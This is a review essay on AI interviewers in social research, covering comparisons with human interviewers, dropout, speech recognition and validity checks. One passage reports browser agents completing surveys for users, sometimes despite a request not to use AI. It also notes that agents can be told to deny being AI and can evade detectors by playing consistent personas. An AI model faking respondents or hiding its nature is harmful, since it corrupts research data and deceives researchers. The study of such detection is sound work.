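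The first day of the experiment probably makes the AI look better than it should in this comparison. The researchers threw out that day's faulty AI interviews but kept the four human ones, which drew unusually vague answers. Without that day, human interviewers could have an advantage of up to 0.9 points, nearly the distance between "somewhat specific" and "mostly specific" on the scale.

The specificity ratings in the study by Wuttke and colleagues also lean towards human interviewers, so a modest human advantage seems more likely than none. Confirming a gap of 0.2 points would take about 120 interviews in each group instead of about 20. The paper by Gårdhus and colleagues on the AInterviewer platform also reports results from the Copenhagen experiment, so it is not a separate piece of evidence.

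All 22 skipped questions came from five students in the AI group, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Guven and colleagues suggest that students may have felt less social pressure to answer a machine, that they may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that its constant probing may have become repetitive. The skips count against the AI because the researchers lost those answers. But a student who would rather not answer a human interviewer may type something vague out of politeness, and a vague answer can be harder to spot than a skip.

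### What sociologists and respondents thought

Geiecke and Jaravel compared GPT-4o (May 2024 version) with more highly trained interviewers. In their first test, sociology PhD students from Harvard and the London School of Economics (LSE) graded 20 AI interviews held by text chat. A grade of 3 meant the AI did as well as an average human expert could have done in the same chat, and a 5 meant it matched the best. The average grade was 2.95, and no interview got a 5. The graders had to imagine the expert, and they often imagined different ones. Two people grading the same transcript agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41).

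The July 2025 version of their paper, which Guven and colleagues overlooked, adds human interviewers. Four PhD students or recent graduates from LSE and Oxford conducted interviews face to face and by text chat, and GPT-4o conducted others by text and by voice. Eight sociology PhD students graded transcripts without being told which kind of interview they were reading. They gave each interview two grades, one relative to what an expert could have achieved by text chat and the other relative to what an expert could have achieved in person.

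| Interview | Average grade, compared with an expert by text chat | Average grade, compared with an expert in person |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average rests on 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the AI's lead over humans in text chat could easily be due to chance. The voice AI scored higher than the face-to-face interviewers by one standard and lower by the other, so neither is clearly better. The clearest result is that human interviewers did worse by text chat, where their grades relative to an in-person expert averaged 2.3, compared with 3.6 face to face. Guven and colleagues therefore tested human interviewers in text chat, the setting that suits them least.

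The graders worked from transcripts even when the interview took place in person. If an interviewer noticed that a participant was close to tears and changed the subject, the graders saw only the abrupt change. This probably lowers the grades of face-to-face interviews, though nobody knows by how much.

Geiecke and Jaravel also asked the people GPT-4o had interviewed whether they would prefer an AI or a human interviewer next time. After interviews about the French election, 49% chose an AI, 15% chose a human and the rest did not mind. More people also chose an AI than a human after interviews about what makes life meaningful (43% to 19%) and about education and careers (36% to 15%). These volunteers had not been interviewed by a human on the same subject, so their answers show only that they found the AI interview acceptable. They may have found it pleasant partly because the AI did not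 press them very hard.

The evidence that AI interviews go deeper than open text fields is stronger. In their study of meaning in life, Geiecke and Jaravel randomly assigned some people to write in text fields instead of being interviewed by the AI. The people the AI interviewed wrote 460 words on average, compared with 190 for the text-field group. Trained sociologists compared the two kinds of response and judged that the interview gave a deeper understanding of the person in 75% of cases. They preferred the text-field response in 2.5% of cases and were indifferent in the rest. OpenResearch's pilot on stress also suggests that AI interviews go deeper, though it had no comparison group.

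It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the AI's choice of questions. The employees who were asked "can you elaborate?" every time gave answers as rich as those who got tailored probes. GPT-4o may ask better questions than GPT-3.5 did, and people may have more to say about their own lives than about AI values. A study comparing a current model with fixed follow-up questions on a personal subject would help separate these explanations.

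### Answers that hold up eight months later

People can give an interviewer thoughtful-sounding answers that have little to do with how they behave. To check for this, Chopra and Haaland followed up in May 2024 with 266 of the 381 people whom GPT-4 had interviewed the previous summer about why they owned no stocks. They offered participants choices with real rewards, such as insurance against investment losses and a course on investing, and asked them to predict the performance of actively managed funds. Participants' interview answers predicted these choices.

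That is good evidence that the interviews captured something lasting. It does not show whether a human interviewer would have captured more or less, because no human asked the same questions. A good questionnaire might also predict such choices.

The nearest human counterpart to Chopra and Haaland's AI-led interviews is *Rethinking Stock Market Participation* (Duraj, Grunow and colleagues, 2025), which is based on 90-minute interviews with 25 German investors and non-investors. Geiecke and Jaravel judge that the results of the two projects align well. Chopra and Haaland's main finding was that many people believe owning stocks requires knowing how to pick good ones and avoid bad ones. Such beliefs tended to come up late in the interview rather than in first answers, which strongly supports asking follow-up questions. A later survey of 1,000 people found that stock owners and non-owners differed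 in how far they held this belief.

However, agreement on a main theme is a fairly easy test. A researcher can find the same theme in 381 shallow interviews as in 25 deep ones, because brief mentions by many people are enough to show that a subject is common. The difference would be in how well the researcher understands any one person, such as why a man who saw his father lose his savings still buys lottery tickets.

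### Rapport, silence and shared experience

Interpretive researchers object that all of these comparisons leave out part of the evidence. A good interviewer may stay silent for several seconds after a painful answer, and the participant may then add what he had been avoiding. An interviewer who has dealt with debt collectors herself knows to ask whether a participant has stopped answering the phone. A participant who trusts the interviewer may mention a divorce he had planned to leave out. Some of this ends up in the transcript, but someone reading only the transcript cannot tell what prompted the answers or what a different interviewer would have missed.

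Zhang and colleagues, who had GPT-4o interview 15 students by voice about their use of AI, give the most detailed account of software doing this work. They gave the model only a short prompt to see how it interviews by default. Of its 428 turns, 116 were bare acknowledgements such as "wow, that's interesting", 30 restated what the student had said, and only 21 asked for an example or more detail. More than a quarter of the turns with a question contained at least two, although they had instructed the model to ask one at a time. These turns may include probes that were not counted, so 21 is a minimum.

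The researchers describe four kinds of breakdown:

- Students often answered only the first of several questions, and the rest went unanswered.
- In one session, the interview ended while the student was still engaged.
- Long delays left students unsure whether the system was still working.
- The system cut students off, because it could not reliably distinguish a pause from the end of an answer.

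Software that takes a pause for the end of an answer cannot use silence to draw someone out. Developers may get it to wait longer before the next question, but an interviewer also has to judge whether a person is thinking, upset or finished. Even Tirumala and colleagues, most of whom work for a firm that develops AI interviewers, name limited emotion detection and uneven follow-up questions as reasons for caution in qualitative research.

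Five of the 15 students felt more comfortable or more willing to share because no human was observing them, and one who spoke English as a second language liked that the system never seemed confused. But another "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into the answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can find it easier to open up in an AI interview and still give shallower accounts. Word counts would not have revealed this, because students gave answers of about the same length to the AI and to the human researcher who questioned them afterwards, a median of 18.4 and 18.6 words, though on different subjects.

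The students who felt that the AI was listening pointed to moments when it paraphrased them, and several found its stock phrases hollow. A better prompt could produce more paraphrases and fewer stock phrases, so some of what people take for rapport depends on how the interviewer is designed. But each additional paraphrase could also lead the respondent.

*MimiTalk* (Liu and Yu, 2025) found a similar division. Ten researchers each took part in a human interview and an AI interview that followed the same outline, and Liu and Yu analysed the transcripts blind. The AI drew out technical detail as well as an expert did, and it got franker answers about topics such as academic integrity. Human interviewers were better at bringing out cultural context and emotional nuance. Because Liu and Yu built the platform they tested, their findings in favour of humans are more persuasive than those in favour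 of the AI.

Their larger comparison is less useful. In it, 121 AI interviews, most likely run on 2025 models such as GPT-5, scored higher on information richness and coherence than 1,271 human interviews. But the human interviews came from MediaSum, a collection of broadcast transcripts, and journalists interviewing studio guests have a different job from researchers. The richness measure was also based on how unpredictable the words were, and unusual vocabulary doesn't show that the interviewer understood the person being interviewed.

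Two of Small and Calarco's criteria are hard to apply to software. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* had to redefine self-awareness, because a chatbot has none. The paper counted how often the chatbot voiced an opinion or assumption, or a participant reacted to it as a machine. One participant, for example, told it that "they are going to delete you after this". This is a reasonable measure of bias, but it does not replace a researcher's account of how she affected the conversation.

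The other is follow-up from one interview to the next. If a student explains in the fourth interview that she avoids asking for help because her brother is a teaching assistant, a human interviewer may ask the fifth student about relatives at the university. An AI interviewer usually starts each interview with the same instructions. A researcher could read the early transcripts and revise the prompt, as the same researchers suggest, but then later participants would be interviewed under different instructions from earlier ones. Qualitative researchers accept this in order to learn as they go, but someone who wants to compare hundreds of interviews may not.

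### Experts and assistants

Defenders of AI interviewing reply that these objections are based on what an excellent interviewer can do, and that large projects rarely have many interviewers that good. Guven and colleagues give the example of the American Voices Project, a large interview study that relies on research assistants who have learned a particular guide and topic. Guven's team chose their two interviewers to match that level of training, though they would still use experts wherever the budget allows.

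This reply is convincing about the alternatives. A researcher who wants 1,000 interviews has to choose between an AI interviewer, human assistants and a text box, and the sociologists' judgments give her good reason to prefer the AI to the text box. The choice between the AI and the assistants is less clear. In text chat, the AI kept people on topic about as well as the assistants did and got slightly less specific answers, but assistants normally interview people aloud. Guven and colleagues also left out the friendly introduction that interviewers usually use to build rapport, and they expect the human advantage to be larger face to face.

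The software in these studies was weak too. OpenHermes 2.5 dates from 2023, and none of the comparisons with human interviewers used a model released in 2026. Newer models are probably better at following instructions and may ask better questions. The published results may therefore understate both what an AI interviewer can do now and what a human interviewer can do.

For now, the case for using an AI interviewer is strongest where the subject is familiar and the stakes are low. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* similarly recommends AI for short, focused interviews with human oversight. An AI interviewer would suit a study of how a thousand students get help with coursework. It would be a poor choice for interviewing twenty parents about the death of a child, because a badly timed interruption could hurt someone and a researcher could do that many interviews herself.

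## Who takes part, who drops out, and whether a person is answering

The people who rated AI interviews in the experiments above had agreed to take part, and most had stayed to the end. Part of a human interviewer's job is to persuade people to do both. Interviewers explain what the survey is for, offer to come back another day, and tell a tired respondent that only ten questions are left. Tirumala and colleagues point out that recorded telephone surveys usually offer no such encouragement. Respondents also seem more likely to break off (leave before the interview ends) in these surveys. *AI Telephone Surveying* cites a study from 2000 that found a break-off rate of 24% with a recorded voice and 2% with human interviewers.

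Break-off distorts a result only if the people who leave differ from those who stay:

error = share who leave × (average among those who stay − average among those who leave)

Suppose 40% of the people who finish an AI interview distrust AI, and 60% of those who hang up do. If 5% hang up, the survey understates distrust by one percentage point. If half hang up, it understates distrust by ten points, and interviewing more people in the same way doesn't reduce the error. So if the software loses more people than a human interviewer would, the result can change even if it asks every question perfectly.

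### Speaking or typing

In their study of migration attitudes, Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 members of two German online panels to speak with the AI interviewer (317 people), type to it (376) or choose between the two (346). They could analyse only 571 interviews. Participants had to copy an identification number into the interview window by hand, and the researchers lost about a quarter of them because they could not match their interviews with their questionnaires. Most of the others they lost left early or gave fewer than five replies. This drop-out was concentrated among people assigned to speak. Of those who could choose, 72% typed.

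The matching fault has little to do with AI interviewing and is easy to fix, since software can pass the number along automatically. It may still have skewed the sample, because people who mistype a number are probably more hurried or less used to computers than others. Drop-out from voice interviews will be harder to reduce, because speaking requires a working microphone, a reasonably private room and a willingness to discuss immigration aloud. Only 56% of voice users reported no difficulty giving their answers, compared with 79% of those who typed.

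People who spoke still produced about twice as many words as people who typed, averaging 609 against 300. Dropout among people who said little may have raised the voice average, but it cannot explain the doubling. The final analysis included 52% of everyone due to speak, by assignment or choice, and 57% of everyone due to type. Even if the additional people lost from voice had each said only 100 words, the voice average would have been about 570. Typing also seems to be more tiring, since typed replies shortened much more than spoken ones after about the tenth exchange.

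Participants found the AI conversation more motivating than the questionnaire and better at capturing their views, yet many wanted an ordinary survey next time. That preference was strongest among people who had typed, while those who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the AI conversation. Only people who finished the interview gave these ratings, so support for the ordinary survey would probably have been even higher if those who dropped out had also been asked.

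Valli found a larger gap in answer length in her 252 interviews, which ran on the commercial platform Glaut. Spoken answers contained 236% more words than typed ones but only 28% more themes, so typed answers contained roughly 2.6 times as many themes per word. The extra words may include some detail that a theme count misses, but word counts clearly exaggerate the advantage of voice. Participants rated their willingness to open up about the same in both modes, and 55% said they preferred typing for comfort and privacy.

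Offering a choice of mode should keep more people in the study, but it makes their answers harder to compare. If talkative people choose voice, an analyst can't tell how much of the difference in answer length is due to the mode. Revilla and Couper (2026), in *Expanding Survey Response Options*, tested a compromise for open questions in web surveys, comparing three ways to encourage voice answers while still allowing alternatives. One of the three asks for a dictated answer first.

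### AI interviewers on the telephone

Online participants have usually set aside time for a study, whereas people who answer the telephone may be busy with something else. *AI Telephone Surveying* describes a study in which an AI interviewer built by VKL Research called 104 members of a panel run by the survey company SSRS. The first author, Danny Leybzon, and two co-authors work for VKL. All 104 panel members had chosen to take their surveys by telephone and had completed at least one before, so they were easier to persuade to take part than the general public.

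The full questionnaire was a real SSRS survey with 123 questions that took about 30 minutes. In the second of two rounds of calls, in April 2025, the researchers randomly gave some people a version with 46 questions. Seventy people picked up. The introduction told them they were speaking to an AI, and 29 hung up during it. The other 41 answered at least one question, and 30 finished.

Break-off among those who started was therefore 27%, close to the figure for recorded voices in the 2000 study, though the surveys differed and may have counted break-offs differently. Length mattered a lot. Only 57% of those who started the long version finished it, compared with roughly nine in ten for the short version, assuming random assignment gave it to about half of the 41.

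More people dropped out during the introduction than during the questions. But no human interviewer called a comparable group, so nobody knows how many of the 29 objected to the AI and how many would have hung up on any caller. Comparing AI and human callers matters most for deciding whether to replace telephone interviewers, and it would cost little to do.

Between the March and April rounds, VKL reduced the delays and stopped the voice from stuttering. The share of people who stayed past the introduction rose from 42% to 59%, and completion of the long version among those who started it rose from 32% to 57%. The better software probably helped, but other differences between the rounds may have too. The researchers called the same 104 people both times, so anyone who had disliked the March call could ignore the April one. The questions and the days of the week also changed.

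The reports of comfort have a similar weakness, because they leave out the 29 people who hung up during the introduction. Human interviewers phoned only people who had answered at least one of the AI's questions. After the second round, 6 of the 24 who responded said they felt more comfortable with the AI than with a person, whereas nobody had said so after the first round. On the other hand, a human asked the question, and some respondents may have been too polite to say they preferred the AI.

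Respondents can also finish an interview without paying attention to it. A couple of them gave the same reply to a series of questions without listening to them in full, which survey researchers call straightlining. Human interviewers often learn to spot this and stop the survey, but VKL's software could not detect it. Leybzon and his colleagues suspect that people feel less accountable to a machine. If so, the lack of a human listener, which is supposed to make people franker, may also make them careless.

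Lang and Eskenazi (2025), in *Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI*, tried AI calls on a larger scale. Both worked at 60 Decibels, a company that measures the social impact of businesses, and they kept their choice of models confidential. In November 2024 their system made 2,539 calls in Peru, mostly to university students who were customers of a client. It spoke Spanish with a Peruvian accent. People received a text message the day before, and those who finished could win a pair of headphones. The calls produced 131 complete interviews, or 5.2%. Another 200 people received links to a call in their web browser, and 11 of them, or 5.5%, finished.

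These rates are far below the 29% of SSRS panel members who finished in April. But the Peruvian figure includes everyone who never picked up, and the people called had not joined a survey panel. Without human callers for comparison, it is unclear whether 5.2% is good or bad for this population. Lang and Eskenazi also have no feedback from people who dropped out.

The successful interviews lasted seven minutes on average, compared with the roughly 15 that Lang and Eskenazi would expect with a human interviewer. The AI usually accepted brief or vague answers, where a person might have asked for more. Shorter interviews may lose fewer respondents, so accepting less detailed answers could have raised the completion rate. Three people called the AI back after missing its call, and Lang and Eskenazi considered their answers especially rich, but people who return a survey company's call are hardly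 typical.

### What job applicants chose

A hiring experiment gives the clearest evidence of how people react when an AI replaces a human interviewer. Jabarian and Henkel worked with the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions to randomly assign 67,056 eligible applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026). Of these, 53,660 went to either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and the remaining applicants could choose between the two. The AI identified itself at the start, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

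Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI. Among those interviewed by the AI, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7% had technical problems. Applicants found the AI less natural than a human recruiter but rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 6.0% with human recruiters to 3.3% with the AI.

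The AI group also received more job offers, 9.73% against 8.70%. Jabarian and Henkel counted everyone assigned to each group, including people who refused or had technical trouble, so excluding those people could not make the AI look better. Studies of AI research interviews often compare only the people who finished, which gives up much of the benefit of random assignment. After the experiment, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG with the title Chief AI Economist. Random assignment and preregistration limit how much this could have affected the results.

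In the revised 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute much of the AI's advantage to consistency. Its interviews varied less than those of many different recruiters but still responded to each applicant. This supports the case for using one interviewer, though we cannot tell from a higher offer rate whether the AI makes the same error with everyone.

People have much less reason to accept an AI in a research interview than in a job interview. Job applicants want something from the conversation, and may lose the chance of a job by refusing. Jabarian told Poets&Quants, in *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, that many wanted to start work the next day and that the AI was always available. Many, especially women, also reported feeling less judged. Someone asked about immigration in a survey loses nothing by declining. Applicants are also expected to present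 themselves in a flattering way, which survey researchers try to keep respondents from doing. The 78% is therefore evidence that people can accept an AI interviewer when it gets them something they want, but it doesn't predict how many would accept one in an opinion poll.

Even job applicants often don't complete AI interviews. In *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, a company invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to a 30 to 40 minute AI interview, and 1,108 of them, about a quarter, completed it. Applicants could not choose a human interviewer instead, so it is unclear whether the others objected to the AI or had lost interest in the job.

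People who choose an AI may also differ from those who choose a human. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, applicants who chose the AI had lower scores on tests of language and analytical skills. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model in which applicants pick the interviewer they think will make them look better, so an employer can learn something about them from the choice. In a survey, if less confident people choose the AI and more confident people choose a human, a difference between the two sets of answers may have little to do with the interviewer. Researchers could ask everyone for their preference first, then ignore it for a randomly selected group. This would show how the interviewer affects people with each preference, and how many leave when they don't get their choice.

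### Accents and languages

Some people want to take part but have trouble making themselves understood. Tirumala and colleagues report an error rate of nearly 11% of words for live transcription in English. At that rate, a 600-word spoken interview would contain about 65 errors. Many would be harmless, but recognition can be worse for strong accents, and researchers know less about other languages. A person who has to repeat an answer three times may give up, so errors can both distort some speakers' answers and cause those same speakers to drop out.

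Human listeners also struggle with accents and noise. Leybzon and his colleagues found several recordings in which the AI had understood a reply that human reviewers could barely make out. The researchers worked for the developer or its partner, and they don't report how often reviewers understood a reply that the AI had not. A fair test would compare errors and break-off by accent when human and AI interviewers call similar people.

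Mistakes are harder to find when software also processes the answers. In the system behind *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* (2025), one model conducts health surveys by telephone and GPT-4o then extracts the answers from the transcripts. If a transcript turns "fifteen" into "fifty", GPT-4o has no audio to check it against. Keeping the recording would let someone check, but a recording is more sensitive than a transcript. Wuttke and colleagues kept transcripts of their voice interviews but no audio.

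People gave Nesta richer answers in their own language, but this may have had little to do with the AI, since a human interviewer who spoke that language might have done as well or better. However, a small research team can rarely hire an interviewer for every language its participants speak. Without such interviewers, people who speak little English either stay out of the study or rely on a relative to interpret, which makes some subjects very hard to discuss.

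Anthropic's interviews reached people in 159 countries. A project like this can include many people whom an English questionnaire would exclude, but its researchers probably can't read most of the transcripts. A question that is neutral in English may be leading in Tamil, and translating the transcript into English could hide the problem, so bilingual reviewers would need to read a sample in the original. Spoken interviews also help people who cannot write easily in their first language, but speech recognition may work poorly in the languages these people speak.

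### Answers written by a chatbot

An AI interview can also fail because the participant is using AI. Guillaud reports that some participants in Nesta's early trials of AI interviewing consulted ChatGPT to find the "right" answers.

To find out how common this is, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They used the online panel Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Their software recorded copying, pasting and typing, and flagged people who copied a question and pasted in outside text, or who pasted text for every open question. At the end, participants could also admit to having used AI.

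In the basic version of the survey, these signs pointed to AI use by 8% of Prolific participants and 84% of those on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, but the difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. Xu and Malkin had no proof of who had used a chatbot, and they counted using one to polish one's own answer as AI use. Doubling the length of the survey on Prolific did not increase suspected use, though both versions took no more than ten minutes.

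The suspicious answers would look good by some of the standards researchers apply to AI interviews. They had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the other answers. Long, detailed replies may therefore mean that an AI interviewer is doing a good job, or that a chatbot is answering. The suspicious answers were also more alike. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, people who seemed to be answering for themselves asked for its deletion 29.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for suspected chatbot users. At those rates, the request would appear in 28% of answers in a survey with 8% chatbot answers, and in 14% in a survey with 84%.

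Software can also fill in a survey by itself. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity that operate a web browser for their user. Each agent attempted the survey 90 times. Google's Gemini agent refused every time, Claude finished 35 times and Perplexity's agent finished 28 times. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Claude refused in all 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent finished seven. Claude and Perplexity's agent nearly always said they were AI when asked. These results date quickly, and Xu and Malkin note that users could give agents more detailed instructions, including telling them to lie about being AI.

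Text alone is a poor way to detect AI use by someone determined to hide it. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had several LLMs answer three real surveys and compared their answers with human ones. Existing detectors readily caught simple chatbot use, but their performance fell towards chance when an agent played a complete person with a consistent background. Combining several behavioural clues worked better, raising the detection score by 0.14 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a user who knows about a clue can instruct the agent to avoid it. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026), which examines four surveys, also reports limits to automated detection and finds that researchers still need to read the answers.

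When few participants cheat, a large share of the people a detector flags can be honest. Suppose 8% of participants use a chatbot, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. About 42% of the people it flags would be honest. Some of them may have pasted in an answer they drafted elsewhere, or used a translator because they were writing in a second language. Removing everyone who is flagged would exclude people whom a multilingual interview was meant to include.

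No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether live follow-up questions expose people who use chatbots to answer. In a text interview, each new question requires another round of copying and pasting, which may discourage someone who cheats to save effort. But an AI agent can answer thirty follow-ups as easily as one. Asking for a concrete event is not a safeguard either, because an agent playing a person can invent a bad day at work and refer to it later, and the AI interviewer may respond warmly to the invented story.

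Voice interviews should make casual cheating harder, because someone reading a chatbot's answer aloud may pause too long and then speak in finished paragraphs. But the technology that lets an AI conduct a spoken interview also lets one answer it. Telephone surveys of known panel members are better protected because the company calls a number it already holds, though this cannot prove who is speaking.

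Researchers could test how well reviewers detect AI answers by asking volunteers to answer for themselves, use a chatbot, or hand the interview to an agent. Half of each group would type and half would speak, and the reviewers wouldn't know who was in which group. With 100 interviews in each of the six combinations, the researchers could estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about eight points. They should pay a bonus to volunteers who escape detection, because people who cheat for money also try not to get caught.

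## How researchers can protect the validity of the data

If a survey organisation finds that one of its 20 interviewers has been leading respondents, it can discard that person's interviews and keep the other 95%. But a fault in an AI interviewer's prompt affects every interview, so a researcher who finds it after 5,000 interviews may have to discard them all. Researchers therefore have to start most safeguards before the first interview.

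The AAPOR task force (Rothschild and colleagues) proposes four criteria for judging any AI tool in survey research. The table shows how the task force would apply them to an AI interviewer.

| Criterion | Question | Ways to check |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the interviewer do the intended job, and does every respondent get asked about the same thing? | Test that fixed rules hold; read transcripts from tests and a small first batch of interviews |
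| Performance | How well does it do the job? | Compare its transcription, and its decisions about when to probe, with those of human coders |
| Sensitivity | Do results change with the model, the prompt or the way respondents express themselves? | Try other models and prompts, and test accents, typos, slang and emojis |
| Reliability | Does it produce consistent results under the same conditions? | Repeat fixed test conversations; calculate intra-interviewer correlations |

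The task force lets researchers choose their own measures and passing thresholds but asks them to do so before fieldwork, which keeps them from relaxing the thresholds once they have seen the transcripts. Most of these checks concern how the interviewer behaves, and none compares respondents' answers with the truth. An interviewer could therefore pass them all and still lead people to exaggerate how much they exercise.

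### Keeping the interviewer the same

Researchers who use a commercial model can specify a date-stamped version, as Wuttke and colleagues did, and save the settings and the full prompt with every interview. Even so, Guven and colleagues point out that a provider may add instructions that researchers cannot see, and can withdraw a model at any time. Withdrawal matters most for a survey that runs every year, because the researchers then have to switch models and cannot run the old one again for comparison.

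An open model on the researchers' own server avoids these problems. Nobody else can alter it, and another team can run the same interviewer years later. The main drawbacks are the need for hardware and technical staff and, usually, a weaker interviewer. Guven and colleagues used a model with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The open models that Geiecke and Jaravel tried were more than 50 times larger, too large for the computers most social science departments own. Small open models have improved since then, but researchers would have to test whether a newer one interviews well.

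The temperature setting matters less. Guven and colleagues set it to 0 for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the respondent had already answered a question, and to 0.7 for writing probes. A temperature of 0 throughout would make the probes more repeatable, but the software and hardware that run the model would still introduce some randomness. It would not reduce bias, since an interviewer can ask the same slanted question every time.

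Researchers should also check whether the system keeps information from earlier interviews. If it does, one respondent's answers may affect the questions that later respondents get. Turning the memory off prevents this, but it also stops the system from using earlier interviews to guide later ones, a practice that qualitative researchers value.

Rothschild and colleagues recommend running fixed test scenarios at intervals to detect changes during fieldwork. For example, a researcher could write an answer that mentions one cost and one benefit of immigration, and send it to the AI interviewer 95 times before fieldwork and 95 times halfway through. If the share of follow-up questions about costs has fallen from 70% to 50%, she has about an 80% chance of detecting the change. These tests are cheap because they need no respondents. They do not repair the interviews already collected, but she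 can learn from them that the two halves of the sample may have been interviewed differently.

### Catching bad follow-up questions

Researchers can pilot the interviewer with assistants who pose as difficult respondents, as Wuttke and colleagues did. The task force would also test whether the interviewer follows rules it must never break, such as reading questions word for word. For instance, if a respondent says "most of the time" and the options include "often", the interviewer should ask which option fits instead of choosing one itself. The task force warns about loops in which the software keeps probing after someone says "don't know".

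Researchers can then do a soft launch, in which they run a small number of real interviews and read the transcripts before continuing. Guven and colleagues lost only four interviews when their system malfunctioned on the first day, because they were running a few a day and noticed the problem. An online study that opens all its places at once could collect hundreds of interviews before anyone reads one.

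Piloting doesn't catch every problem. Wuttke and colleagues found in 2025 that their AI interviewer missed the kind of follow-up question it had asked in pre-tests. Researchers who pose as respondents know what a good interview needs and may supply it unintentionally.

Software can also check each question before the respondent sees it. In *Disclose with Care*, Ziwen Li, Ziang Xiao and Tianshi Li describe a chatbot that went off course and skipped required follow-ups in early pilots. They added two LLM checks. One can send a message back for rewriting if it is off topic or does not contain exactly one question, and the other decides whether the conversation has covered the planned follow-ups. After that, every pilot interview finished and covered its topics. A similar check could reject questions that mention something the respondent has not said, though nobody appears to have tested this.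 Checks make respondents wait, and Chopra and Haaland gave up a more elaborate arrangement because the wait would have been too long.

If the model only writes probes on fixed questions, as in AInterviewer, every respondent hears the main questions in the same words. A stricter version also fixes the wording of the probes. The model decides only whether an answer needs a follow-up, and the software then asks "Can you say more about that?" This wording cannot introduce an idea that the respondent did not have. In the study of 399 employees, answers to fixed follow-ups were about as good as answers to GPT-3.5's tailored ones, although people enjoyed the conversation less. Fixed follow-ups therefore seem worth using in a survey that compares groups, but not in an interview about someone's childhood, where the next question has to depend on what the person has said.

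After fieldwork, human coders should read a random sample of transcripts. They can look for leading probes, invented probes that attribute to respondents something they did not say, and missed probes, where an unclear or surprising answer got no follow-up. Missed probes are the easiest to overlook because nothing in the transcript shows where they should have been. To find them, coders could read each answer on its own and decide whether it needs a follow-up before seeing what the interviewer did. LLMs can help count these faults, but the task force warns against relying on them alone to judge other LLMs, partly because they tend to prefer text that LLMs wrote.

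One of the task force's sample disclosure statements describes a human review of 10% of 500 hour-long interviews. If a fault occurs in 2% of interviews, 50 randomly chosen transcripts have a 64% chance of including at least one example, and 149 have a 95% chance. This chance depends far more on the number of transcripts reviewed than on the percentage, so 149 would also be enough for a study of 80,000 interviews. Listening to 149 hour-long recordings would take each coder about four working weeks.

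Two people should code each transcript, because these judgments are difficult. Guven and colleagues had two coders rate how specific answers were on a five-point scale. The coders gave the same score only 53% of the time, though they were within one point 94% of the time. Coders would probably agree more often on a yes-or-no question such as "Did the interviewer mention anything the respondent had not?"

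An interviewer's questions can each be reasonable and still be slanted as a set, so researchers also have to count them. For example, they could compare how often the interviewer asked supporters and opponents of immigration about the other side of the argument.

### Measuring the bias that remains

Rothschild and colleagues suggest calculating the intra-interviewer correlation by treating each model configuration as a separate interviewer. A researcher could prepare five configurations, each a different combination of model and prompt, and randomly assign each respondent to one. She would then have some chance of detecting differences in the answers they get, and their errors would partly cancel out. If the configurations differ as much as human interviewers with an intra-interviewer correlation of 0.02, the typical error in a survey of 1,000 people falls from 0.145 standard deviations with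 one configuration to about 0.07 with five.

Using five interviewer configurations takes more preparation than using one, because each model may need its own prompt and tests. It also does not remove any bias that all five share. For a survey that tracks opinion over time, the most useful comparison is between last year's interviewer and this year's. Randomly assigning respondents to one or the other in the same wave shows how much of any change in the results comes from the new interviewer.

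To detect a bias that every configuration of the AI interviewer shares, researchers need a comparison group that had no AI interviewer. Suppose 4,000 people have the AI interview and 1,000 randomly chosen others answer the same closed questions on a plain web form. The researchers then have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference on an evenly divided question. Answers on the web form aren't perfectly accurate either, but respondents have no interviewer to please, and the form costs less than the interviews it replaces. A group with human interviewers is much more expensive, but it is worth paying for when the AI would replace human interviewers, since it also shows how many more people refuse or leave when the interviewer is an AI.

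When records exist, researchers can correct the bias as well as detect it. Suppose an AI interviewer asks 4,000 people whether they voted in the last election, and 78% say yes. Looking people up in the official register takes staff time, so the researchers check a random 400. Of these, 316 (79%) had said they voted. According to the register, 46 of those 316 had not voted, and 2 people who had said no had in fact voted. The true number is therefore 272, or 68%. The interview overstated turnout by 11 points, and the researchers subtract this from the figure for the whole sample:

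corrected estimate = 78% − (79% − 68%) = 67%

| Estimate | Turnout | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 AI interviews, uncorrected | 78% | ±1.3 points |
| The 400 register checks alone | 68% | ±4.6 points |
| AI interviews, corrected | 67% | ±3.4 points |

The uncorrected estimate has the narrowest margin of error but is about 11 points too high. The corrected estimate has a wider margin because the researchers measured the overstatement in only 400 people. They would have to check about 740 people to get the same margin from the register alone, so the AI interviews save them about 340 checks. The saving depends on the interviews being right about most individuals. Here 352 of the 400 answers matched the register, and with many more errors the interviews would add little.

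Statisticians call a general form of this method prediction-powered inference. Rothschild and colleagues mention it for samples that combine people's answers with AI-generated ones, but the arithmetic works just as well for answers an AI interviewer collects from people.

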